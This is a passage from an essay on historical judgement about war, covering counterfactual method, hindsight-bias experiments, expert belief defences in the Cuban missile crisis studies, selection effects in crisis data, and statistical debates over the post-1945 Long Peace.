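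Richard Evans, in *Altered Pasts* (2013), found wishful thinking throughout counterfactual history and called the genre inherently conservative. Ferguson, one of his main targets, replied in *Forum on "Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis"* (Elman, Ferguson and Mueller, 2017). Ferguson rejects the charge of conservatism and says that Evans underrates how far small causes and individual choices can change history.

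To guard against wishful thinking, Ferguson considers only alternatives that people at the time thought about and wrote down. Lebow and Levy find this too strict, since some people are afraid to keep records and some records do not survive. Ferguson asks how else anyone could learn what options people had in mind. His rule is sensible for cabinet decisions but doesn't suit accidents, because the driver at Sarajevo could have avoided his wrong turn whether or not anyone had written down that possibility.

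The sceptics' objection that the method is biased towards accidents and individuals is stronger. The historian Francis Gavin shares this worry, because it is much easier to imagine a change in an assassin's aim than in a social structure. But the method can also support the view that an individual made little difference. Frank Harvey, a political scientist, studied Al Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, the failures of American intelligence and the pressure of public opinion, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war in Iraq too. According to Elman and colleagues, Harvey thinks most scholars compare Bush's war only with a peace under Gore, and neglect the possibility that Gore would also have gone to war.

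Levy also criticizes scholars on the other side who use counterfactuals to show how easily history could have changed, then describe with great confidence what would have happened next. He points out that saying what Germany would have done in 1916 after a peaceful 1914 is as hard as forecasting the future.

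## Experiments on judging the past when the outcome is known

A historian who asks how likely war was in July 1914 already knows that it broke out. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing the outcome shifts people's estimates of how likely it was. He gave students at Israeli universities a 150-word account of Britain's 1814 campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal, a war few of them would have heard of. In the account, the Gurkhas were few but brave, and the mountains suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to fighting on plains, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

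One group read only this account. Four other groups read it with an extra sentence at the end saying how the war turned out, and each of these groups got a different ending. Everyone then divided 100 percent among the four possible outcomes. These were the averages, with 20 readers in each group:

| Outcome | Estimate by readers who got no ending | Estimate by readers who got this ending |
|---|---|---|
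| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

People who read an ending thought the account pointed towards it more than other readers did, whichever ending it was. Fischhoff repeated the test with other students and three more stories, one about a near-riot in Atlanta and two about patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, readers who got an ending gave it a higher probability than those who did not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The odds they gave it were roughly double on average, and the increase was largest for the endings that had seemed least likely.

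Fischhoff called this "creeping determinism". But only about 2 percent of the readers who were told an ending gave it a probability of 100 percent, so most still thought the war could have gone another way. The experiment therefore shows why people overestimate how likely a war was, but it doesn't fully explain why a historian would call one inevitable.

The endings also changed which facts people thought important. On a seven-point scale, readers given no ending rated the importance of the officers' hard-won caution at 4.28. Those who believed the British had won rated it at 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

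Changing an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable. A judge who knew of four similar wars, two of which the Gurkhas had won, might put the Gurkhas' chances at 50 percent. If the Gurkhas then won a fifth war, their record would be three out of five, and 60 percent would be a better estimate. People go wrong when they think they would have said 60 percent before the fifth war.

Fischhoff tested for this mistake by giving 80 other students the endings and asking them to answer as if they did not know them. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In another experiment, students guessed what people who did not know the ending had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. A critic who says that Grey or Bethmann Hollweg should have seen the war coming is making the same kind of guess about someone else's view.

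Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also studied how people remember their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Many events that people had called very unlikely or impossible then took place. But when the same people tried to recall their forecasts up to six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they thought had happened. They recalled calling almost none of those events unlikely. People who misremember their forecasts this way have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

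### How large the effect is

Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely followed the version in which readers have to ignore the ending. According to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, the study had 890 participants, and those who knew the ending gave it a higher probability by an average of 0.60 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the typical person who knew the ending gave it a higher probability than did about 73 percent of those who didn't know it.

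In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) ran the same version with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12 standard deviations. FORRT lists one more failed attempt, from 2024. Both failed attempts also looked for a link with symptoms of depression, and their main results are worded almost identically, so they may not be fully independent.

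Two meta-analyses give steadier estimates of the effect by combining many studies. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) used 95 studies, 12 of them unpublished, and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Both found larger effects for trivia questions, such as the distance between two cities, so an estimate for judgements of real events should be somewhat lower than these averages.

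An effect of this size would not make a careful historian's work worthless. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham calculated that the bias might change no one's decision in some situations and the decisions of as many as 27 percent of people in others. But almost all the participants spent a few minutes on a subject that meant little to them. A historian of 1914 has spent years learning why the war came, and psychologists' explanations of the bias suggest that such long study could strengthen it.

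### Why a good explanation makes an outcome look certain

In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish three beliefs that make up the bias. People may misremember their own forecast ("I said it would happen"), think the outcome was bound to come ("It had to happen"), or think they personally could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). The belief that an outcome had to happen matters most for claims of inevitability, and it depends heavily on how well people can explain the outcome.

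Fischhoff suggested that people who learn an outcome immediately combine it with everything else they know about the event, so easily that they do not notice their view has changed. They may also reason backwards from the outcome to its causes. He compared this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone coming from the entrance could have got lost. Or, when estimating how likely the event was, they may start from 100 percent because it did happen, and then lower the figure too little.

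Later studies support the view that explanation matters. According to Roese and Vohs, more coherent stories produce more hindsight bias. Surprising outcomes can also increase it, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. This may be why later writers thought the war had been coming for years, despite the shock of August 1914. The shock gave them a reason to look for deep causes, of which there were many.

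Counterfactuals can reduce or increase hindsight bias. Thinking only that the July Crisis might have ended in peace should make the war look less certain. But the claim "If Grey had warned Germany in early July, there would have been no war" also gives a satisfying reason why the war came, and Roese and Vohs report that counterfactuals that do this can increase hindsight bias. A historian who uses this claim to show that the war was avoidable may therefore leave readers feeling that, given Grey's silence, it was certain.

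Pride and blame also affect how people judge the past. People who had some control over a bad result tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while onlookers tend to say they knew it would happen. Roese and Vohs offer this as one way to reconcile studies that had seemed to conflict. If this also applies to wars, a war will look less foreseeable than it was in ministers' memoirs and more foreseeable than it was in journalists'.

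Some of the bias may be a by-product of learning. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Groß and colleagues (2023) found that people's memories of their old estimates shifted even when they learned only the true values of other, similar things. The same people also became better at estimating new cases. Someone who studies many crises may therefore get better at forecasting but remember their own earlier views less accurately.

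### Remedies

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), in which Fischhoff looks back on his original study, concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, and that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might do more good. For a war, that means reading what people wrote before it began, in the order they wrote it.

Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias either. The older meta-analysis found less bias among experts, but Roese and Vohs note that the newer one, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias.

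The best-known remedy for hindsight bias is to "consider the opposite", which means explaining how an outcome that did not happen could have happened. Roese and Vohs call it consistently effective. In one of their examples, physicians read about a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Those who first had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias than the others, though still some.

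Guilbault and colleagues found that studies trying to reduce the bias did not show smaller effects than other studies. Their comparison pools all such attempts, so the ineffective methods may mask an effective one. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that any remedy works well everywhere.

Asking people for too many alternatives can make hindsight bias worse. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) again used the war between the British and the Gurkhas, this time with 79 American students. Most of the students learned that one side had won. Some of these then had to list two ways the other side could have won, and others had to list ten. All of them estimated how likely they would have thought the actual result was if they had not known it.

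| What the students did | Average probability of the reported result |
|---|---|
| Learned no result and listed nothing | 48% |
| Learned the result and listed nothing | 58% |
| Learned the result and listed two alternatives | 54% |
| Learned the result and tried to list ten alternatives | 68% |

The students found it hard to think of ten alternatives, and averaged fewer than nine. Sanna and colleagues argue that the students took this difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have gone any other way. Related experiments support this explanation. Roese and Vohs report that the effect disappeared when researchers led people to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. Roese and Vohs recommend considering no more than two or three alternatives. But the experiment with the students is weak evidence that considering two helps. The fall from 58 to 54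 percent was not statistically significant, and with about twenty students in each group, chance could easily have produced it or hidden a larger one.

Another possible remedy is to write the prediction down beforehand. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 study in which Hartmut Blank and colleagues studied 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Some had registered their predictions before collecting data and some had not, but this made no difference to how expected their results seemed to them afterwards. The study relied on the researchers' own reports. Even if a written forecast does not change how expected the outcome later seems to its author, it lets other people check what the author predicted.

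### Experts and their theories

Unlike the students who read about Nepal, specialists in international politics often have a theory to defend. Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow studied these specialists in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). A covering law is a general rule that explains particular events. One example is the rule that nuclear weapons deter states from attacking each other.

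In two surveys, of 87 and 63 specialists, Tetlock and Lebow asked about close-call counterfactuals, such as the claim that there would have been no war in 1914 if the archduke's driver had not taken a wrong turn. An expert can resist such a claim by denying that the small change was possible, denying that it would have altered the outcome, or accepting both and arguing that history would soon have returned to its course. They found that the more strongly specialists believed in a general theory, the more they rejected close calls that would count against it. Someone who is sure that nuclear deterrence works, for instance, has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis nearly ended in nuclear war.

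The tendency was stronger among people with a high need for closure, who would rather have a definite answer than leave a question open. Psychologists measure this need by asking people how much they agree with statements about, for example, their dislike of uncertainty.

The specialists may still have been right. If deterrence is reliable, experts who know this should doubt stories in which it almost fails. The surveys also cannot show whether the experts' theory caused their doubts, since some may have adopted it because they had examined the supposed close calls and found them unconvincing. It is still a problem when a theory's supporters use it to dismiss the cases that could count against it.

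Tetlock's earlier article, *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), gives better evidence that experts apply a double standard. He again found that experts rejected close calls that threatened their explanations of the past, which he called the "I was not almost wrong" defence. But experts whose own forecasts had failed were fond of close calls, because these allowed them to say "I was almost right". For example, an expert who had predicted in the late 1980s that Soviet hardliners would keep control could argue that the August 1991 coup against Gorbachev would have succeeded if the plotters had been more competent.

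That argument may well be true, but experts whose forecasts had succeeded could have said just as truthfully that they had almost been wrong, and they seldom did. Experts with a high need for closure were again the most likely to use both defences. A commentator who called a war impossible is therefore likely to say afterwards that only a freak accident caused it, and one who predicted a war that never came is likely to say that it nearly happened. Each explanation needs checking against evidence from the crisis, because the commentator would have had a motive to give it whether or not it was correct.

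### Judging the missile crisis day by day

Tetlock and Lebow also ran experiments on the Cuban missile crisis to see whether they could make experts rely less on these theories. The crisis lasted from 16 October 1962, when Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles, to 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed to remove them. The experts judged it in two ways.

To draw an inevitability curve, an expert names the moment when a peaceful ending became certain, then estimates the probability of peace on each earlier day, producing a curve that rises to 100 percent. To draw an impossibility curve, the expert names the moment when every more violent ending became impossible, then estimates the combined probability of those endings on each earlier day, producing a curve that falls to zero.

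The crisis had to end either peacefully or violently, so the two curves should be mirror images. An expert who gives peace a 70 percent chance on 22 October should give war 30 percent on the same day. If the estimates for any day don't add up to 100 percent, we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the true probability. This makes the method especially useful for studying single events, because it needs only two answers about one crisis, while measuring calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes.

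In the first experiment, 76 experts drew both curves, some starting with how peace became certain and others with how war became impossible. Each expert's probabilities of peace and war added up to 1.04 on average, close to the correct total of 1. Tetlock and Lebow then used only the first answers, adding the probability of peace from one group to the probability of war from the other. The total was 1.19, so at least one group's estimate was too high. Historians usually ask only one of these questions. Someone writing a book on why the crisis ended peacefully may never have to say how likely war was, so nothing forces the two answers to be consistent.

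The second experiment, with 64 experts, tested what happens when people imagine the alternatives in more detail. Some of the experts judged six kinds of violent ending separately instead of judging war as a single possibility, distinguishing, for example, between conventional and nuclear fighting. Among those with a low need for closure, the probabilities of peace and of the six kinds of war added up to 1.38.

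Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had described it in *Support Theory* (1994). When they asked students for the chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes, the average answer was 58 percent. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73 percent. According to the theory, people judge a possibility by how much evidence for it comes to mind, which the theory calls its support, $s$:

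$$P(\text{war}) = \frac{s(\text{war})}{s(\text{war}) + s(\text{peace})}$$

Breaking war into kinds reminds people of ways it could start that they had overlooked, so the kinds together have more support than "war" had as a whole. The formula does not explain all of Tetlock and Lebow's findings. It implies that the probabilities of war and peace, each taken as a whole, should add up to 1 even if different people judge them, but in the first experiment they added up to 1.19. How the question was asked must also have affected which evidence the experts thought of.

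Imagining the alternatives weakened the experts' reliance on theory. The correlation between their general beliefs and their judgements of the crisis fell from 0.61 to 0.27 when they considered the separate kinds of war. Squaring these figures shows that their theories accounted for about 37 percent of the differences between experts before, and about 7 percent after. An expert who had felt sure that deterrence would hold now had to think about a particular clash at sea or air strike, for which the general rule was less useful.

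The same exercise therefore made the experts less dogmatic and less coherent. It most affected the open-minded experts, those with a low need for closure. In the surveys, a low need for closure had made people readier to accept that history could have gone otherwise, but in this experiment it made them more likely to assign too much probability to too many possibilities. Experts with a high need for closure resisted the new scenarios, as they had resisted close calls, so their probabilities added up to nearer 1.

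A total of 1.38 does not show which estimates are too high. Suppose an expert gives peace 70 percent and the six kinds of war 68 percent between them. If every estimate is too high in the same proportion, the corrected chance of peace is 0.70/1.38, or about 51 percent. If only the estimates for war are too high, the chance of peace is still 70 percent. The separate estimates for each kind of war may even add up to a more accurate figure than a single estimate for war, because people who judge war as a whole may overlook ways it could begin. So the experiment does not show whether the missile crisis was more or less dangerous than historians had thought.

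Tetlock and Lebow also predicted that experts on the missile crisis would contradict themselves. If peace became inevitable on a certain day, then war became impossible on that same day. They expected experts to put the first date earlier than the second, leaving a "twilight zone" in which peace was already certain and war was still possible. The missile crisis experts did not do this, but specialists on the rise of the West did when Tetlock and Lebow asked them when Western domination of the world became inevitable and when every alternative to it became impossible. One likely reason for the difference is that the crisis lasted thirteen days and has a thorough record and an obvious end point on 28 October, while the rise of the West took centuries and scholars do not agree on when it began. If so, the contradiction is more likely in claims that a war was bound to come "sooner or later" than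 in claims about a particular week.

Only 26 to 31 percent of the specialists whom Tetlock and Lebow approached took part. Those who did may have been unusually interested in counterfactuals, or unusually hostile to them, so the surveys are a poor guide to how many experts hold a given view. The low response rate matters less when comparing experts who judged war as a whole with those who judged it in six parts, since both groups came from the people who agreed to take part.

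Forecasters face the same difficulty. A planner who writes out five detailed ways a war could start may stop assuming that war is impossible, but then overestimate its likelihood because the five stories are easy to picture. Judging from the 1.04 in the first missile crisis experiment, a partial safeguard may be to have the same person estimate the chances of both war and peace, and revise both until they add up to 1. The planner would also need to describe how peace could last in as much detail as how it could fail. Otherwise the two estimates could add up to 1 while the one for war was still too high.

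## Which crises and predictions are remembered, and how often costly wars occur

Hindsight bias affects how people judge the crises they examine. But people first choose which crises to examine, and they usually choose ones that ended in war.

If five crises out of 100 become wars, a commentator who says "no war" every time is right 95 times. A later book about experts who failed to foresee wars will quote only the five wrong predictions, so its readers will see zero correct out of five. A commentator who says "war" every time is wrong 95 times but would seem always right to anyone who looked only at those five crises.

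Someone who says "no war" in all 100 crises will be right 95 times without any skill. A better forecaster might give a 40 percent chance of war in ten of the crises and about 1 percent in the other 90. If four of the ten and one of the 90 became wars, those forecasts would have helped a government decide where to send its diplomats. The book could still truthfully report that the expert never expected a war, because no forecast was above 50 percent.

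Confident denials are also easy to find, because somebody makes one in almost every crisis. If prominent people had called war impossible before four of the five wars and 90 of the 95 peaceful endings, only about 4 percent of the crises with such a denial would have become wars (4 out of 94), compared with 17 percent of those without one (1 out of 6). A denial would then have been a sign that war was less likely, even though four of the five wars followed one.

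### Warnings of wars that never came

People also forget warnings when the crisis ends peacefully. Nobody invaded Yugoslavia after Sherman Kent's board warned of an attack in 1951. Writers still cite the board's estimate to show how vague words for odds can be, but seldom as a false alarm. (One such miss does not show that Kent's own odds were wrong, since an event with a 65 percent chance fails to happen about one time in three.)

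George Friedman and Meredith LeBard gave a bolder warning in *The Coming War with Japan* (1991). They argued that without a common Soviet enemy, the United States and Japan would compete for control of the Pacific and go to war within about twenty years. The two countries are still allies, and people now mention the book mostly to make fun of it. In *The Next 100 Years* (2009), Friedman again predicted a war between them, this time for around 2050.

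A warning can also look wrong because it prevented the war. If a government withdraws an ultimatum after hearing that it will lead to war, and no war follows, a simple count will include the warning as a false alarm. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating the condition in advance, for example "war is likely unless Vienna drops its demand for a military occupation". Then a peaceful ending counts against the forecast only if Vienna kept the demand.

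### Whether people can tell what will matter

A fair record of forecasts would have to include crises that nobody later found interesting. Saving only predictions about events that look important at the time would not be enough. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that nobody can know at the time which events are important, because an event's importance depends partly on what happens afterwards. Even an observer who knew everything about the present could not tell how later historians would see it.

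In 2019 researchers from Microsoft and Columbia University tested Danto's argument on almost two million cables that American diplomats sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians had chosen 1,723 of them for the official published record of American foreign policy. The researchers gave each cable a score for how important its sender seemed to think it was, based on markings such as secrecy and urgency. They also trained a machine-learning model on the cables from before 1979, including their text. Then they checked how well each method picked out the 168 cables from 1979 that the historians had chosen:

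| Method | Cables it picked | Correct picks | Chosen cables it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders' own markings | 770 | 17 | 151 |
| Machine-learning model | 200 | 27 | 141 |

The senders' markings predicted the historians' choices far better than chance. About 2 percent of the cables they marked were in the historians' selection, compared with about 0.05 percent of all cables from that year. But the senders failed to mark nine in ten of the cables that historians later selected. One cable that the model ranked near the bottom was an unclassified administrative message about the State Department's policy against hiring gay people, which now looks like part of an important change.

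The test is limited because the historians did not read all two million cables, nearly half of the model's 173 wrong picks were about the same subjects as its correct ones, and the cables were not forecasts of war. But the result is still a good reason to choose which forecasts to keep by a rule fixed in advance, such as keeping those about every crisis that meets some definition.

Historians can test some of their judgements in a similar way. *Predicting the Past* (2026) proposes that they write down what they expect missing or secret records to show, then check whether they were right when those records become available. For example, a historian who thinks a government was ready to fight in a crisis could predict what its sealed minutes contain.

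### How many crises become wars

The share of crises that end in war depends on what counts as a crisis. *Project compiles 200 years of conflict data* (Jones, 2023) describes a count by the political scientist Douglas Gibler and his team at the University of Alabama. They looked for every threat, display or use of force between states from 1816 to 2014, and found about 1,900 confrontations. These led to between 80 and 90 wars with more than 1,000 military deaths, a rate of 4 or 5 percent.

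The International Crisis Behavior project uses a stricter definition, counting a crisis only if leaders see a serious threat, have limited time to respond and face a real possibility of fighting. Its *Version 16* lists 512 such crises between 1918 and 2021. Rao (2026) reports in *Revenge of the Experts* that, of those after 1945, about a quarter involved no violence, a third had minor clashes, another quarter had serious clashes, and 17 percent reached full-scale war.

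| Starting point | Period | Outcome | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any threat, display or use of force | 1816–2014 | War | 4–5% | Jones |
| Crisis | After 1945 | Full-scale war | 17% | Rao |
| Crisis that began with a non-violent military move | After 1945 | Serious clashes or war | 19% | Rao |
| Crisis that began with words, or political or economic acts | After 1945 | Serious clashes or war | 23% | Rao |
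| Crisis that began with violence | After 1945 | Serious clashes or war | 61% | Rao |
| Crisis in which leaders saw a threat to their state's existence | After 1945 | Serious clashes or war | 69% | Rao |

The 61 percent figure is of limited use as a warning, because the violence that starts a crisis may already be the war. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, it was obvious without a base rate that fighting was likely. The 19 percent figure for troop movements and shows of force is more relevant to a forecaster, who usually has to judge a crisis before anyone has fired.

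Researchers could lower all these figures by including milder cases. *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) collects disputes that fall just short of the project's definition of a crisis. If 17 of 100 crises become wars, adding 100 near crises that do not become wars would cut the share to 8.5 percent, though the risk in each dispute would be unchanged.

The share of disputes that become wars also depends on how war is defined. Williams explains in *What is War?* that the older Militarized Interstate Disputes data treat wars as separate from disputes, so a dispute leaves the data once it becomes a war. The Alabama team rebuilt the record after finding thousands of errors in it, including conflicts for which they could find no evidence. Williams reports in *Uncertainty* that the share of disputes that became wars was nearly a quarter in the worst decade and far lower in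 many others.

All these figures make "no war" the safer guess in a typical crisis, but none is low enough to justify calling war impossible. They mostly cover wars far smaller than the one Bloch and Jordan had in mind. General wars among great powers are so rare that no data set contains enough of them to give a reliable rate.

### What trade and expected costs do

Many people who called a great war impossible cited trade as the reason. Political scientists have tested whether trade reduces conflict by comparing pairs of countries over many years, with mixed results. In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that between 1950 and 1985, pairs with more trade relative to the size of their economies had fewer military disputes. Katherine Barbieri studied 1870 to 1938 in *Economic Interdependence* (1996) and found that pairs closely linked by trade were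 more likely to have disputes.

Expected conflict may also reduce trade, since companies avoid investing in trade with a country that may soon be an enemy. When Omar Keshk and colleagues allowed for this in *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004), they found that trade no longer reduced conflict. Håvard Hegre and colleagues replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010) that trade did reduce conflict once the model properly accounted for countries' size and the distance between them.

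In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found that two countries that trade a lot with each other are less likely to fight, because a war would disrupt that trade. But countries that trade a lot with the rest of the world are more likely to fight each other, since they can replace the trade they lose. A forecaster who cites the growth of world trade as a reason a particular war won't happen may therefore be citing something that reduces the economic losses from that war.

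In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) studied the opening moves of 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. They conclude that a government can be more confident of avoiding violence when its adversary would lose a lot by fighting, especially when the adversary's citizens and allies want to avoid an excessive response. Low stakes and non-violent opening moves also help. The study infers these losses from features such as alliances and levels of democracy, so it does not measure how much destruction leaders expected.

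The evidence supports the modest version of the cost argument, that high costs make war less likely. If high costs reduced the risk of war in a crisis from 10 percent to 3 percent, a hundred crises would still lead to about three wars, instead of ten.

### States choose which crises to enter

Fear of a costly war may have most of its effect before a crisis starts. Deterred governments never make the demand, so there is no crisis to appear in the data. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) shows that this can reverse the apparent effect of a threat.

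In each of 200 hypothetical quarrels, one state might attack a neighbour that has a powerful ally. In half of them, everyone knows that the ally will probably fight, while in the other half its intentions are unclear. In each half, ten of the 100 possible attackers are determined to get what they want and 90 are opportunists looking for an easy gain.

When the ally is known to be committed, the opportunists stay out and only the ten determined states start a crisis. After the ally threatens war, two back down and eight attack. When the ally's intentions are unclear, all 100 states start a crisis. After the ally makes the same threat, 80 opportunists and two determined states back down.

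| | Ally known to be committed | Ally's intentions unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Possible attackers | 100 | 100 |
| Crises | 10 | 100 |
| Wars | 8 | 18 |
| Share of crises that end in war | 80% | 18% |

The known commitment prevents ten wars. But a researcher who studies only the crises will see threats by committed allies fail 80 percent of the time, and may conclude that commitments are useless or even provoke attacks.

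Fearon uses this to explain a dispute over real cases. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett studied 58 crises in which a state threatened to defend another, and found that the threat worked in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein examined much of the same history and accepted only ten cases as real tests, with at most two successes. They excluded cases with little evidence that the attacker meant to attack or the defender meant to fight. Lebow and Stein blamed the failures on leaders' psychological biases. In Fearon's account, they had kept the cases in which both sides were most determined, where even rational leaders would often fail to deter each other.

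He finds the same pattern within the July Crisis. Austria-Hungary's leaders already expected Serbia to fight, so Serbia's mobilisation was convincing but could not stop them. Riezler's diary suggests that Bethmann Hollweg thought a war with Russia and France about as likely as one confined to Serbia, which means he gave Russia at least an even chance of fighting. Russia's preparations soon convinced Berlin that Russia would fight, but Germany did not back down. German leaders thought Britain the least likely to fight, and on 4 August some still doubted that it would. Yet Grey's warning of 29 July was the one that led Bethmann to urge restraint on Vienna.

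In 1903, by contrast, Germany was using warships to make Venezuela pay its debts and did not expect the United States to object. President Theodore Roosevelt gathered a large fleet in the Caribbean. Historians still disagree about how seriously he threatened war, but Germany agreed to arbitration. It had started the crisis expecting an easy success, so a fairly weak threat could change its mind.

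Fearon chose these cases to illustrate his theory, and a few examples cannot show how large the effect usually is. But they fit the argument of *War Is in the Error Term* that a forecaster needs to know something the government making the demand has missed. In late July 1914, Germany had not fully taken Britain's intentions into account, while the size of the armies and the likely damage to trade were already known.

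The problem extends beyond deterrence. Signorino (2002) calls all of history "one grand selection model", because governments' choices determine which cases exist to study.

### Why a run of peaceful endings is weak evidence

Each time a crisis ends peacefully, the next one looks safer. If ten crises each carry an independent 5 percent risk of war, the chance that at least one leads to war is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

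There is also a 60 percent chance that all ten end peacefully. This is the most likely result even if governments have not learned to manage crises, though someone who has watched ten end peacefully may feel that they have.

Ten crises in a row would end peacefully 90 percent of the time if the risk of war in each were 1 percent, 60 percent of the time if it were 5 percent, and 11 percent of the time if it were 20 percent. Ten peaceful endings therefore count strongly against a risk of 20 percent but barely help distinguish 1 percent from 5. Europe's leaders had an even shorter record before July 1914. If we count the two Moroccan crises, the Bosnian crisis and the Balkan wars as four chances of a general war, a 20 percent risk each time would still have given a 41 percent chance of avoiding a general war all four times.

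The crises may not be independent either. If governments learn from each settlement, so that the risk starts at 5 percent and falls by half a percentage point each time, the chance of at least one war in ten crises is 24 percent. If each settlement leaves someone more determined not to give way again, so that the risk starts at 5 percent and rises by one point each time, the chance is 63 percent. An observer who had only counted three or four peaceful endings could not tell whether the risk was falling or rising, and would need evidence about what the losers of each crisis had decided to do next time.

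### The long absence of great-power war

The longest period without direct fighting between great powers began in 1945, unless one counts the fighting between American and Chinese troops in Korea. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period the Long Peace. The psychologist Steven Pinker made it central to his argument in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined.

Pinker calculated that if great-power wars had continued at their 1495 to 1945 rate, the chance of only one in the next sixty-five years would have been one in a thousand. The result depends heavily on the period chosen. Levy counted four such wars between 1815 and 1914, which suggests a chance of about 4 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of no great-power war from 1945 to 2026 is also about 4 percent, and the chance of no more than one is 16 percent. The evidence for a real change therefore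 looks much weaker if the Korean War counts as a great-power war.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller counted only the largest wars, those that engulf the whole international system, and found about two per century over five centuries. If the chance of such a war is 2 percent a year, the probability of eighty-one years without one is about 19 percent. The peace would have to last about 150 years before that probability fell below 5 percent.

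*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) covers all 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the timing looked random. The wars' sizes roughly followed a power law, in which most wars are fairly small and a few are enormous. Clauset illustrates this with the heights of Americans. If heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone could pass a very long line of the short people and wrongly conclude that giants no longer existed, just as a long run of smaller wars could wrongly suggest that enormous ones no longer happen.

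Clauset then simulated histories in which the risk of a large war, defined as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, never changed. In reality, there were 19 such wars from 1823 to 1939 and five from 1940 to 2003. In 62 percent of the simulations, at least one 64-year stretch had five or fewer. If the slower rate since 1940 continued, it would take about another hundred years to show that the risk had changed.

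That 62 percent is the probability of a quiet stretch occurring anywhere in the 181 years. The probability that one particular 64-year stretch would be quiet is about 15 percent, by a simple calculation from the average rate, which is also too high to rule out chance. Clauset's use of the higher figure is reasonable if people noticed the years after 1945 only because they were quiet. The lower figure is more relevant if there was an independent reason to expect a change then, such as the invention of nuclear weapons.

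In Clauset's data, large wars became about half as frequent after 1940, and a real change of that size would have saved millions of lives. A test that cannot detect such a change does not rule it out. Clauset accepts that some change may have occurred but argues that it cannot have been dramatic. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he adds that a model with information about who fought and why might need less time to detect a change.

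Other statisticians have found that the pattern of battle deaths changed over time. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the whole range of battle deaths instead of only the largest wars, and concluded that 1950 was the most likely date for an improvement. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, found several changes, in the nineteenth century, around the two world wars and in the late twentieth century. If the pattern has changed several times, it may change again, so this evidence against a constant risk does not show that peace will last.

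Braumoeller is more pessimistic than Clauset. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he found no long-term decline in how often wars begin or how deadly they are, apart from a drop in new conflicts when the Cold War ended. He estimates that a war that has already killed 1,000 people in battle has about a 2 percent chance of becoming as deadly for its combatants as the First World War. Assuming fifty wars a century, he puts the chance that a war in the next hundred years will kill more than 1 percent of the world's population in battle at about 13 percent. The Mershon Center's article goes too far in saying that only chance separates a small war from a very large one, because the sizes of wars can follow a power law even if leaders' decisions determine how large each one becomes.

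Pinker and Braumoeller disagree less than their argument suggests. In a review of Braumoeller's book, Spagat says that much of the book attacks a claim Pinker did not make, namely that war has declined steadily for centuries because people have become more peaceful. Pinker describes an uneven decline that came mostly after 1945 and could reverse. Pinker (2012) lists "a big dose of randomness" among the features of the record and says it should keep people humble. Braumoeller thinks that groups of states with shared rules, such as the Western countries after 1945, can keep the peace among their members for a time, though they make war with outsiders more likely.

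These counts can't show how much of the peace was due to fear of nuclear war, and they show little about smaller wars. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) recorded eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most in any year since 1946. Its data include conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year, so most of the eight were far below Clauset's threshold for a large war.

### Wars that would leave few people to count them

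Both world wars left many survivors who could write about them. A nuclear war might leave few, and that would affect what anyone can learn from the fact that one has not happened.

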